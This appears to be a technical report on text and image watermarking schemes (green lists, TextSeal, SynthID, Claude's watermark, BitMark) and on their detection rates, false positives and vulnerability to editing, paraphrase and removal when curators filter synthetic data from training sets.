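A detection threshold of z = 4 has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so it would wrongly flag about 95,000 of the 3 billion human documents in a large crawl. If the curator tests every document against the keys of 20 providers and flags any match, the number rises to about 1.9 million.

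| Threshold | Human documents wrongly flagged, one key | Human documents wrongly flagged, 20 keys | Length at which the example text reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2.33 | 30 million | 550 million | 45 tokens |
| z = 4 | 95,000 | 1.9 million | 133 tokens |
| z = 5 | 860 | 17,000 | 208 tokens |
| z = 6 | 3 | 59 | 300 tokens |

The last column assumes text like that in the example, with 40 percent green tokens where chance gives 25. A curator can get very low false positive rates with only a moderate increase in the minimum passage length. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.66 lets the curator test 20 keys and still lose only 95,000 human documents, while the shortest detectable passage grows from about 133 tokens to 181. Some providers may have several keys each, and the same correction applies to these. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend switching among keys at random to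 make the pattern harder for outsiders to work out.

Even at the uncorrected false alarm rates, a curator who only wants to discard synthetic text would lose few human documents. Losing 1.9 million documents out of 3 billion is 0.06 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the trained detector Open Pangram on older English pages. False alarms matter more to a curator who wants to study how a provider's output affects the next model. If the crawl contains only a million pages with a detectable watermark, most of the pages flagged at z = 4 with 20 keys are human-written.

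The calculation also doesn't show that false positives can cluster. It averages over all possible keys, but each provider has one particular key, and identical text always gets the same score under that key. If a widely copied cookie notice happens to score above the threshold, the detector will flag every page that contains little else. Removing duplicates before testing prevents most of this clustering.

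### TextSeal

Sander and colleagues published TextSeal in May 2026. It builds on Gumbel-max and addresses each of that method's main weaknesses: identical answers, low-entropy text and dilution.

TextSeal uses two keys to avoid identical answers. For each token, it picks one key at random, choosing the first 90 percent of the time by default. The detector has no record of these choices, so it scores each token under both keys and takes a weighted average. An even split would give the most variety, but the detector would need twice as much text as with a single key. A 90–10 split keeps about 90 percent of the single-key test's strength.

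For low-entropy text, the detector gives more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice, which it estimates by running a small language model over the text. In the imaginary program above, where nine tokens in ten were forced, perfect weighting would cut the length needed for detection from about 6,400 tokens to about 640. The gain in practice is smaller but substantial. With a compressed model of 0.8 billion parameters, the p-value of a typical watermarked answer fell from about 2 in 100,000 to 6 in 10 million.

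The extra model makes detection slower. Sander and colleagues measured 0.007 milliseconds per token for the plain test and 0.115 with weighting. For 3 billion pages of 1,000 tokens each, the plain test would take roughly 6,000 processor-hours and the weighted test 96,000. A large developer could easily run the weighted test on a thousand processors in about four days. A curator could also run the plain test on every page and the weighted test only on borderline ones.

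The detector counters dilution by searching for marked passages. It slides windows of 50, 100, 200 and more tokens along the document, scores each one, and looks for windows or groups of windows that stand out. Testing more windows raises the chance of a false alarm, so the detector multiplies the p-value to compensate. The 2,000-token document from the earlier example would need about 160 windows. If one of them lined up with the 200 marked tokens, the corrected result would be equivalent to z = 3.5, well above 1.55 but still below a threshold of 4.

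Sander and colleagues tested the search by inserting 400-token watermarked answers into Wikipedia text. When they scored whole documents, the signal lost significance (p = 0.01) once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. With the search, the p-value stayed below 0.0001 even at 12,000 tokens, where 3.3 percent of the text carried the watermark. The search also worked when they split the 400 tokens into two or three pieces within an 8,000-token document, but it worked less well with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. The answers came from a model set to choose its words more freely than usual, which strengthens the watermark, so the signal from ordinary chatbot text would probably fade with less dilution.

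There is better evidence for TextSeal's false positive rate than for that of the 2023 green lists. Sander and colleagues ran the detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. At thresholds down to about 1 in 10,000, the plain test wrongly flagged about as many passages as the theory predicts, and the weighted test flagged no more than predicted. At that threshold, filtering a crawl of 3 billion human-written pages would wrongly discard about 300,000. But Wikipedia passages are tidier than most web pages, and a million of them are too few to confirm a rate of one in a billion, which would reduce the loss to about three pages.

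Watermarks in short answers remain difficult to detect. In a test with 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, the answers averaged 150 tokens, and the detector caught 63.3 percent of the marked ones at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. So even if every answer were marked and no one edited the text, more than a third would enter the training set as human. Detection should work much better on longer articles, but a good deal of the web consists of reviews, comments and product descriptions of about this length.

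The watermark does not seem to make answers worse for readers. In 6,000 blind comparisons, people preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, and called the rest a tie. Scores on two programming tests dropped slightly, which the researchers attributed mostly to missing import statements.

### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a text watermark for its Claude models, to comply with European law. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text. The key and a few preceding words determine word choices that would otherwise depend on a random number, such as whether a sky is "overcast" or "grey". The watermark adds no hidden characters and contains no information about the user. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, also from Anthropic, lists the models that now carry it, from Claude Fable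 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice.

A positive result means that Claude probably helped produce the text, though it may not have written it. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human essay, nearly all the words remain the author's and the watermark may be too weak to detect. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though a person supplied all the ideas. A curator who deletes everything with Claude's watermark would therefore also delete translated human writing. For small languages, where translations make up much of the available text, it may be wiser to keep watermarked pages and give them less weight in training.

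Neither document gives a detection rate, a false positive rate or how much text the detector needs. Anthropic also does not disclose how many preceding words the watermark uses, how it manages its keys or how it treats repeated phrases. The detector is in private preview for approved organisations. So the figures Google published for SynthID-Text are only a rough guide to how Claude's version performs.

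Outsiders have struggled to fill these gaps. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect the watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. In the test, a model copies a string of digits and then picks one of four fruits. If the model is watermarked, the same digits should consistently tilt the choice towards the same fruit. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Fable, although Anthropic says the model has one.

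The rule for repeated phrases may be one reason. If the software counts text copied from the user's prompt as repeated, copying digits from the prompt switches the watermark off where the test is meant to detect it. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on a small open model but could not tell whether Claude works the same way.

A redesigned test, in which the model had to assemble the digits itself, did find a large shift on Fable and almost none on two Claude models that did not yet have the watermark. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and it refused some digit strings more often than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the formal result was inconclusive. An open model with no watermark showed a shift of the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added the watermark to those two Claude models and one of them developed a similar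 shift without any refusals.

Together, the results make it likely that the test detected Claude's watermark, but they don't show how often Anthropic's detector would find it in ordinary web pages. To measure that, a curator would need access to the detector and a large set of pages whose origin is certain.

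## Image watermarks: SynthID-Image and BitMark

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a passage of text. A small image, 512 pixels on each side, has 262,144 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. Software can therefore adjust 786,432 values, and nobody notices if they all change slightly. A 200-token paragraph offers at most 200 choices, and for many of them only one token fits.

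A simple scheme shows how much this helps. The key fixes a random pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each value in the picture. To mark the picture, software adds 1 to a value where the pattern has a plus and subtracts 1 where it has a minus, on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector measures how far each value lies from the picture's average, multiplies by the sign in the pattern, and adds everything up. With N values, the mark contributes N to this total. The picture itself contributes noise. If its values typically lie 50 levels from the average, the noise has a standard deviation of 50√N, so the expected score is

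z = N / (50√N) = √N / 50 ≈ 17.7

The 200 green-list tokens in the earlier example scored 4.9.

The signal gets weaker if the mark carries a message, such as the name of the model or a user number. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes a design that lays the message out as a pattern across the picture, so a longer message leaves a smaller area for each bit. If the simple scheme had to carry 136 bits, each would get about 5,800 values and a score of only 1.5, and about 6 percent of the bits would be wrong. To filter a training set, a curator needs only a mark that indicates its own presence, which the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) calls a *zero-bit* watermark.

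A watermark made with this simple scheme would not survive long on the web. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail that holds the signal, and cropping misaligns the pattern with the detector. Flat images such as logos also have little texture to hide the changes.

### Marking during or after generation

Some methods build the watermark into the generation process. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model gradually turns into a picture, and the detector runs the process backwards to recover the pattern. *Post-hoc* methods instead use a separate program to alter the finished picture.

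Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain why Google DeepMind chose a post-hoc method, which marks images after they are generated. One encoder can mark the output of every Google image model, and one decoder can find the marks, even after Google replaces a model. A mark made during generation is tied to a particular model, so the detector has to change when the model does. Tree-Ring also has to run the model backward to detect a mark, which takes a lot of computation, and Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run far more often than marking. They list creating training data among the uses of detection.

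The drawback of post-hoc marking is that it always alters the picture. Some methods that mark images during generation provably avoid any loss of quality, though they can make a model's pictures less varied. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) observe in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that industry has largely settled on post-hoc marking.

### How SynthID-Image learns its mark

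Nobody designs SynthID-Image's pattern by hand. Two neural networks learn it together, an encoder that marks pictures and a decoder that looks for marks. Training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder receives a picture and returns a nearly identical marked version.
2. Software edits the marked picture at random, for example by cropping it, compressing it or applying a colour filter. It edits an unmarked picture in the same way.
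3. The decoder gives each edited picture a score.
4. The training program adjusts both networks so that marked pictures score higher and unmarked ones lower.

In symbols, let f be the encoder, g the decoder, x a picture and τ a random edit. Training minimizes the average of

loss(g(τ(f(x))), "marked") + loss(g(τ(x)), "unmarked"), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A higher ε gives a tougher but more visible mark. Because the edits happen during training, the encoder learns to put the signal where it will survive them.

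The trained decoder serves as the key, since nobody can test a picture without it or a service that runs it. Gesny and Giboulot criticize most recent image watermarks for having no separate secret key, which makes them easier to forge.

The mark also depends on the picture. Google's team trained the encoder to make marks that stop working if someone copies them onto a different picture. Otherwise, someone could copy Google's mark onto a real photograph, and a curator would discard the photograph as synthetic.

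Google can also leave some pictures unmarked. Gowal and colleagues suggest this for nearly uniform images, where any change is easy to see. A curator's watermark filter would treat these unmarked images as human-made, just as a text watermark filter does with short factual answers.

By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID-Image. It can update the decoder at any time but cannot re-mark images that are already online. A curator with images from several years will therefore need to be able to decode every version of the mark.

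### Choosing the threshold

For a text watermark, theory predicts how often unmarked text will reach a given score. Gowal and colleagues reject similar formulas for images because the decoder's output bits do not behave like fair coin tosses. Instead, they compare each picture with a *calibration set* of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of calibration pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

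If 4 of 9,999 calibration pictures score at least as high as the one being tested, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05 percent. Flagging every picture with p at or below 0.1 percent gives a false positive rate of at most 0.1 percent, provided the curator's unmarked pictures resemble the calibration set. A calibration set of holiday photographs might give the wrong threshold for scanned maps.

With n unmarked pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so certifying a false positive rate of one in a million takes about a million unmarked pictures. A large developer could collect that many pictures from before 2022.

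The method can also compare a picture with a set of marked ones. If the result is unclear, the system can return no verdict, and a curator could keep the picture but give it less weight in training.

### The SynthID-O test

The published results are for SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partner companies. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common edits, including rotations, noise, text overlays and Instagram-style filters. They compared SynthID-O with several published methods, including Watermark Anything (WAM) and Video Seal from Meta and TrustMark from Adobe. They set each method's detection threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

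In the "worst" test, with each edit at the most severe setting in its range, SynthID-O detected 99.72 percent of the marked pictures, and WAM, the next best, detected 83.37 percent. The researchers chose the ranges so that people could still recognize the content and find the picture acceptable. Both rates are averages over all 30 edits and do not cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

| Edits at their most severe setting | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q |
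|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits | 99.7% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Colour changes | 100% | 84.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Changes of shape or position | 99.97% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 25.8% |
| Several edits combined | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 21.5% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to web data, because a picture may go through a screenshot, a crop and two rounds of compression before a crawler finds it. When edits are applied at random strengths, the overall gap narrows, with SynthID-O at 99.98 percent and WAM at 90.62 percent.

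Google ran this test on its own product and presumably trained SynthID-O on many of the same kinds of edit, while the rival methods used their published settings. SynthID-O's lead is large enough that it is very likely the most robust of the group, but its detection rate on unfamiliar edits could be lower. The test pictures were all photographs, so the results don't show how well the mark survives in logos, line drawings or pixel art, which Gowal and colleagues call difficult cases. At the test's false positive rate, a curator would wrongly discard a million of every billion human pictures.

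To check whether watermarks were visible, Google showed people 1,000 generated pictures, with or without a mark, and asked them to look for flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the methods tested. Some other methods scored well on automatic quality measures but poorly with human judges.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in 2026, which has made a little outside evidence on detection available. For *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) collected 200 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 from X, which had already removed their signed metadata. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of them and in none of 200 older photographs from Flickr. With only 200 photographs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent.

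The checker found the first marks in pictures posted on 25 April 2026, and from that day on it found them in 36 of 55 pictures (65 percent). The other 19 may have lost their mark, or people may have generated them before OpenAI began marking. So the mark can survive an upload to X, but the test does not show how often. Hive, a commercial trained detector, caught 168 of the 200 generated pictures, mainly because it did not depend on OpenAI having marked them, and it raised no false alarms.

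### How BitMark nudges a generator

BitMark is much closer to the green lists used for text. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) propose it as a protection against model collapse. A provider would use it to keep the images its models generate out of the training data for its next model, as Google hoped to do with its translations in 2011.

Infinity is an image generator that generates a picture as a string of bits. It starts with a very coarse version and adds detail in 12 further stages, using more than 336,000 bits for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each group of 32 bits serves as a token.

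A watermark on whole tokens would not work well, because the detector has to convert the finished image back into bits and makes errors in doing so. About 77 percent of the individual bits come back unchanged, but only about 2 percent of the tokens do, since one wrong bit changes the whole token.

BitMark therefore works on pairs of neighbouring bits, where 01 and 10 are green and 00 and 11 are red. The software raises the chance that each bit will differ from the one before it. The boost, δ, works as it does for green lists in text, so it seldom changes a bit the model was nearly certain about. Most of the less certain bits encode fine detail, so the software can change about 37 percent of the bits without spoiling the picture.

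### Detecting BitMark

The detector converts the picture into bits, counts the green pairs and computes a z-score in the same way as for green lists in text. In one test, 57.6 percent of the pairs in marked pictures were green. With about 336,000 pairs, the share expected by chance is 50 percent with a standard deviation of 0.086 percentage points, so z is about 88. Text would need tens of thousands of tokens to reach that z-score.

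Real photographs, however, vary more than the coin-toss theory predicts. Kerner and colleagues measured 1,000 unmarked ImageNet photographs and found that the green share averaged 50.05 percent. Its standard deviation was 0.17 points, twice the predicted value. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 4 percent of human photographs would exceed z = 4, compared with the 3 in 100,000 that the theory predicts. A curator would therefore have to set the threshold using real photographs, as Google does. A much stricter threshold would still detect unedited marked pictures, which score very high, but it would miss more of the edited ones.

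Kerner and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1 percent of unmarked pictures, ten times the rate in Google's test. They consider this rate acceptable for training data but warn that it could become a problem with trillions of samples.

| Edit (BitMark with δ = 2) | Marked pictures detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 100% |
| Added noise | 99.6% |
| Random crop to 70% | 98.8% |
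| Rotation of up to 20° either way | 99.9% |
| Rotation of up to 50° either way | 56.8% |
| Random rotation of up to 180° | 20.1% |

Large rotations are rare on the web, and Kerner and colleagues suggest that curators straighten pictures with existing software before testing them. When they marked only the last three stages, which add the finest detail, the detector found the mark in 98.8 percent of cropped pictures, compared with 61.6 percent when they marked only the first ten.

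The effect on quality was small. Kerner and colleagues used FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). FID was 33.4 without the watermark, 31.1 at δ = 2 and 29.6 at δ = 3, then rose to 127 at δ = 5. But the researchers also saw flaws in detailed pictures at δ = 3, where FID was best. This supports Google's warning that automatic scores can miss what people see. Kerner and colleagues report no study with human judges.

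Generating a marked picture took 2.6 seconds instead of 2.3, and checking one took 0.45 seconds on a graphics processor. At that speed, checking a billion pictures would take about 125,000 processor-hours. Each additional provider with its own generator would add a similar amount of processing time, because the curator would have to convert every picture into that model's bits.

### Did BitMark prevent model collapse?

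Kerner and colleagues did not test whether BitMark prevents collapse, because they never trained a model on data filtered with it. In their only training experiments, they fine-tuned models on marked pictures to see whether the mark would reappear in those models' output. The protection against collapse is inferred from the detection rates. Google's 2011 paper also lacked a test of training on filtered data.

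The inference is reasonable if the provider's own output makes up most of the synthetic material, as with Google's translations. If 30 percent of a collection is synthetic and only a fifth of that carries BitMark, filtering at the detection rate for cropped pictures raises the human-made share from 70 to just 74 percent. Kerner and colleagues suggest, though they did not measure this either, that a model's own output harms it more than other models' output does. If so, the benefit could be larger than the small rise in the human-made share implies.

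### What happens to a file before the filter sees it

Curators usually build image collections from lists of web addresses. Their software downloads each picture, shrinks it to a standard size (often a few hundred pixels on each side) and saves it again as a JPEG. Many training programs then crop it to a square. These steps can damage a watermark, but curators can avoid this by testing the original download. However, websites often shrink or compress pictures before curators download them, and users crop pictures before reposting them.

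Shrinking an image does little harm to its watermark. *Video Seal* (2024) reports that six methods still recovered at least 98 percent of the message bits after shrinking to 0.32 of the original size. *Pixel Seal* (2025) and the independent benchmark in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) both report that ordinary compression is also a minor problem for most current methods. In the benchmark, Pixel Seal at its default strength kept 99.8 percent of its bits after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting.

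Cropping is much more damaging. When Kazempourradi and colleagues kept only the middle half of each side, or a quarter of the picture, every version of TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. Gesny and Giboulot estimated how much of a message three methods could still carry after different edits, as a percentage of the bits embedded:

| Method | Bits embedded | No edit | JPEG quality 50 | Crop to 0.6 |
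|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| Video Seal | 256 | 85% | 75% | 21% |
| TrustMark | 100 | 98% | 95% | 0% |

*WARP* (2026), a comparison of 32 methods, likewise finds that newer watermarks can carry long messages without visibly damaging the image, so robustness is increasingly the main limit.

Small pictures are also harder to watermark, because each bit gets fewer pixels. Pixel Seal at reduced strength kept 96.5 percent of its bits across the whole benchmark but 93.6 percent in the smallest pictures, which measure 768 by 512 pixels. SynthID-O seems to work better on small pictures. With edits at their most severe, it detected more than 97 percent of marked ImageNet pictures at their original sizes, which average 469 by 387 pixels.

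A curator who knows which message to expect can detect a watermark even if some of its bits are wrong. Assuming that unmarked pictures give random bits, requiring about 65 percent of the bits to match keeps the chance of a false alarm below one in a million. In the benchmark, Pixel Seal at a slightly reduced strength returned all 256 bits correctly in only 32 percent of compressed pictures, but every compressed picture met the 65 percent threshold.

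A watermark detector raises fewer false alarms when the curator knows which message to look for. TrustMark's own detector accepts any message that fits its error-correcting code. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested it on four versions of each of 85 unmarked pictures, and it raised false alarms on 5.9 to 15.3 percent of them, depending on the TrustMark model. A curator who used it as a filter would discard far more human pictures than Google's or BitMark's thresholds allow. If the provider puts a different number in every user's pictures, the curator cannot look for a single message, and checking millions of possible messages would increase false alarms again. SynthID-Image avoids this problem by scoring the presence of a mark separately from the message.

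If a picture loses its mark, a provider could still compare it with a database of *fingerprints*, short descriptions of every picture the provider has generated. The best method that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested recognized 75.5 percent of altered copies, with a false match in one of every ten million comparisons. At that rate, a database of about 99,000 pictures would give about one false match for every hundred new pictures. With ten billion pictures, as many as Google has marked, there would be about a thousand false matches for each human picture checked. Fingerprints are therefore useful mainly for smaller collections, or as a second check on pictures that already look suspicious.

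### Partly edited photographs

The strength of a post-hoc image watermark doesn't indicate how much of the picture a model changed. If someone asks an image model to remove a lamp post from a photograph of a street, and the provider runs the result through a post-hoc encoder, the whole picture gets a full-strength mark even though a camera recorded nearly everything in it. Claude's text watermark, by contrast, stays weak when Claude only lightly edits a person's text.

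The opposite problem arises when someone pastes a generated dog into a real photograph. Only the dog carries a mark, and the rest of the picture lowers the overall score. With BitMark, a fully marked picture scores about 88, so a picture with a tenth of its area marked would score about 9, and one with a twentieth marked would score about 4. These estimates assume the bit patterns survive being moved to a new position, so real scores would probably be lower.

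WAM's decoder maps which parts of a picture carry a mark, so a curator could cut out the dog and keep the street. But the map would not help with the lamp post, because the encoder marked the entire photograph. Gowal and colleagues leave the detection of partial marks, which they call "fractional watermarks", to future work.

Even with a perfect map, the curator would have to decide what counts as synthetic. Discarding every marked photograph would remove many real scenes that people had only retouched, and it would remove more of them as phones and photo editors add generative tools. A provider could make the choice easier by using the watermark's message to record whether an image was generated from scratch or edited from a photograph, and SynthID-O's 136-bit message has plenty of room for that.

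## How watermarks are lost, removed and forged

A watermark filter lets a synthetic page into the training set as human writing if editing or a deliberate attack has removed the page's mark, and it discards human writing if someone has forged a provider's mark on it.

Everyday editing is probably the biggest of these problems for a curator. People who post a chatbot's text trim it, fix awkward sentences or translate it, which weakens the watermark as a side effect. Fewer people strip watermarks on purpose, and most of them presumably want to fool a teacher, a customer or a search engine. Some of their text also ends up in web crawls, but ordinary users very likely produce far more.

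### Light edits and excerpts

Most text watermarks choose each token with a seed computed from the tokens before it, so one changed word spoils the evidence at several positions. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, work out how much. Suppose an editor replaces a fraction δ of the tokens at random, and the seed depends on the preceding h tokens. A token still counts as evidence only if the editor left both it and the h tokens before it alone. The share of the signal that survives is therefore

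(1 − δ)^(h+1)

The detector cannot tell which positions survived, so it has to count the spoiled ones as well, and they add noise. To be as detectable as before, the text must be longer by a factor of 1 / (1 − δ)^(2(h+1)):

| Tokens replaced | Seed uses only the key | Seed uses one preceding token | Seed uses four preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times longer | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
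| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 4.2 | 35 |

The 200-token green-list passage from the earlier example used a seed based on one preceding token and scored z = 4.9. Replacing one token in ten would lower its score to about 4.0. With a four-token seed, which SynthID-Text uses, the same edits would lower it to 2.9.

Randomly scattered replacements are close to the worst case. If someone rewrites 20 tokens in a row in a 200-token passage, a scheme with a four-token seed loses those 20 and the next four, or 12 percent of its evidence. If the same 20 replacements are scattered at random, it loses about 41 percent. People often rewrite one sentence and leave the next alone, so a filter should usually do better on real edits than the table implies.

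A watermark can also avoid the problem by not using preceding tokens. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence and detects the watermark by finding the best alignment between the text and the sequence. With two open models, 35 tokens were enough for detection at a 1 percent false positive rate, even after random edits to 40 to 50 percent of the tokens. The method did much worse with a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers left less choice of words. Those answers had a median length of around 100 tokens, and only about a quarter of them were detectable at the same false positive rate.

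Quoting only an excerpt weakens a mark because the score shrinks with the square root of the text's length. Sixty tokens from the 200-token example would score about 2.7, and any human text around the quotation would lower the score further. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports tests on 600-token documents with a quarter of the text marked. The results are given as AUC, the probability that a marked document scores higher than an unmarked one. The introduction reports an AUC above 0.95, but the results section reports one below 0.85, apparently for similar mixtures.

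Even the higher figure would be poor for filtering. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means the detector catches about half of the marked documents at a 1 percent false positive rate, and only about 5 percent at a threshold of z = 4.

### Paraphrase and translation

Rewording a whole text usually does more damage, but some schemes withstand it much better than others. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, to reword answers of more than 1,000 tokens that carried green-list watermarks. The reworded answers averaged about 900 tokens, and the detector's false positive rate was 0.1 percent.

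| What the green list depends on, besides the key | Good paraphrases that lost the mark |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Unigram) | 1–11% |
| The preceding token | 26–38% |
| The token itself and one token from a short window (SelfHash) | 0–3% |
| The sum of the three preceding tokens | 71–92% |

In long texts, ChatGPT removed the SelfHash mark in 16 to 20 percent of cases, more often than DIPPER did. According to earlier research that Jovanović and colleagues cite, DIPPER can already remove most watermarks reasonably well from texts under 400 tokens, which make up a large part of the web.

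Paraphrasing also weakens SynthID-Text, as its four-token seed would suggest. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, quote results from *Watermark under Fire* (2024), a large comparison of text watermarks. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8 percent on unedited text to 49.8 percent after moderate paraphrasing. A single pass through ChatGPT brought detection below 30 percent for every scheme in the comparison. Detection also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. When green-list texts from two models underwent the same attack, the detector found 85.8 percent of those from OPT and 33.4 percent of those from Llama 3.

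Watermarks did even worse in Tamim and Khan's own tests, but these tests are weak evidence about watermarks in general. The researchers generated 30 marked texts per scheme, and the detectors missed 70 percent of the green-list texts and 80 percent of the SynthID-Text ones before anyone had edited them. Paraphrasing removed the green-list mark in all 100 attempts, but those attempts used only nine texts, all of which the detector had originally caught.

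The threshold for SynthID-Text was also poorly chosen. The detector counted a text as marked if its average score was above 0.53, whatever its length, although unmarked text averages about 0.5. As a result, 80 percent of the marked texts fell into an "uncertain" band around 0.5, and 5.4 percent of paraphrased human texts counted as marked. A curator can avoid this by setting the threshold on human texts of similar length.

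People can paraphrase better than the machines of 2023 could, but they also leave traces of the watermark. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports a test in which 14 graduate students reworded watermarked answers to remove the watermark, with $100 gift certificates for the most successful. The detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, because the students had kept some of the original phrases and each one preserves a little evidence. Someone who is only adjusting the tone of a blog post will probably keep more of the original phrases.

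Translation probably damages a watermark more than paraphrasing does, because it replaces nearly every token except names and numbers. But the translator or paraphraser is now often a chatbot that adds its own watermark. If someone asks Claude to reword a Gemini answer, Claude chooses the new words, and they carry its mark. A curator who can check only for Google's mark would let the page in, but would catch it if they could also check for Claude's. The experiments above used paraphrasers that added no mark, so they overstate how much detection suffers for a curator with access to many providers' detectors.

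Another approach ties the watermark to the meaning of a passage. *DenMark* (2026), by Ma, Xuan and colleagues, does this for diffusion language models, which fill in a text in any order. Software converts each stretch of text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the watermark's key determines which vector directions score highly. At each step the software tries several wordings, guesses how each would turn out, and keeps the one with the best expected score.

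DenMark detected more marked text than four rival methods in 46 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and rewriting attack. It requires extra computation for every answer, and its detector has to run a second model to measure meaning. That might be acceptable for a few providers, but it would add considerably to the work of checking billions of pages.

Losses of this size would cancel much of a filter's benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, with half of the synthetic ones marked, the filter raised the human share from 76 to 85 percent. If editing cut detection of the marked pages from 90 to 50 percent, the human share would rise to only 81 percent.

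### Why no watermark can survive every attack

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools:

- **A quality judge.** It can tell whether a changed answer to a prompt is at least as good as the original.
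- **A source of small random changes.** Some minimum share of the changes must preserve quality, and a chain of such changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other.

In the proof, an attacker makes random changes to a marked answer and keeps only those that the judge accepts. After enough changes, the result is practically a random pick from all the good answers. The starting answer no longer matters, and neither the judge nor the random changes depend on the key, so the result doesn't depend on it either.

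A detector with a low false positive rate protects human writing because it flags almost no text that is unrelated to the key. The attacker's text is also unrelated to the key, so the detector will almost certainly fail to flag it, which makes removal possible.

If the false positive rate is ε, the simpler version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2. The rate is halved because this version assumes that the random changes work well only among answers of at least median quality. With a stronger assumption, the success rate approaches 1 − ε, or 99 percent for a detector that flags 1 percent of unmarked text.

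When a prompt has only one good answer, no chain of changes can lead away from it, but a provider cannot watermark that answer either.

The theorem does not limit how long the attack can take. The attacker may also change the text's meaning, since a different essay that would earn the same grade counts as a success. In a trial on 200-token news texts, the attack pushed the average scores of three text watermarks below the usual 5 percent significance threshold, with only a slight loss of quality according to GPT-4.

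Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that the assumptions hold in practice. They made up to 1,000 changes to marked texts, then had language models pick which of two original answers each text came from. The models picked correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the changed texts could still be traced to their originals. The best automatic quality judge scored only 77 percent against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, but this fell to about 10 percent after people rejected the results that read worse than the original.

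A text can keep its recognizable subject and structure long after it has lost its watermark, so the 4,555 tests are less decisive than they look. The removal rates are better evidence that the attack was hard to carry out with the models of early 2025. Better judges and rewriting models should make it easier, as Zhang and colleagues predicted.

The theorem is a less serious problem for training data than for a court or a school, where someone has a strong reason to remove the mark from one particular document. Zhang and colleagues define a *weak* watermark as one that survives only a specified set of changes, and they say it can still be used to keep generated text out of training sets. A determined attacker could remove it, but most people whose text a curator collects are not trying to.

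Delbianco and colleagues accept the theorem and propose that providers make narrower promises. A provider would publish how much evidence of the watermark survives particular kinds of editing, for particular lengths and types of text. The detector would report that the evidence supports the presence of a watermark, does not support it, or is inconclusive.

In a simulation of tournament sampling with a single round and a four-token seed, the detector's thresholds were meant to confirm the watermark in at most 1 percent of unmarked texts and rule it out in at most 10 percent of marked ones. With one token in ten replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24 percent of marked 200-token texts and 90 percent of marked 3,200-token texts. Its result was inconclusive for about two-thirds of the shorter marked texts. SynthID-Text usually runs 30 rounds, so its results should be better.

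In the simulation, Delbianco and colleagues also calibrated a detector only on clean text and then replaced 15 percent of the tokens. The detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80 to nearly 100 percent of marked documents. A curator should therefore ask whether a provider calibrated its detector on edited text. Pages with inconclusive results could stay in the training set with a lower weight, as could images with unclear results.

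### Forging a mark

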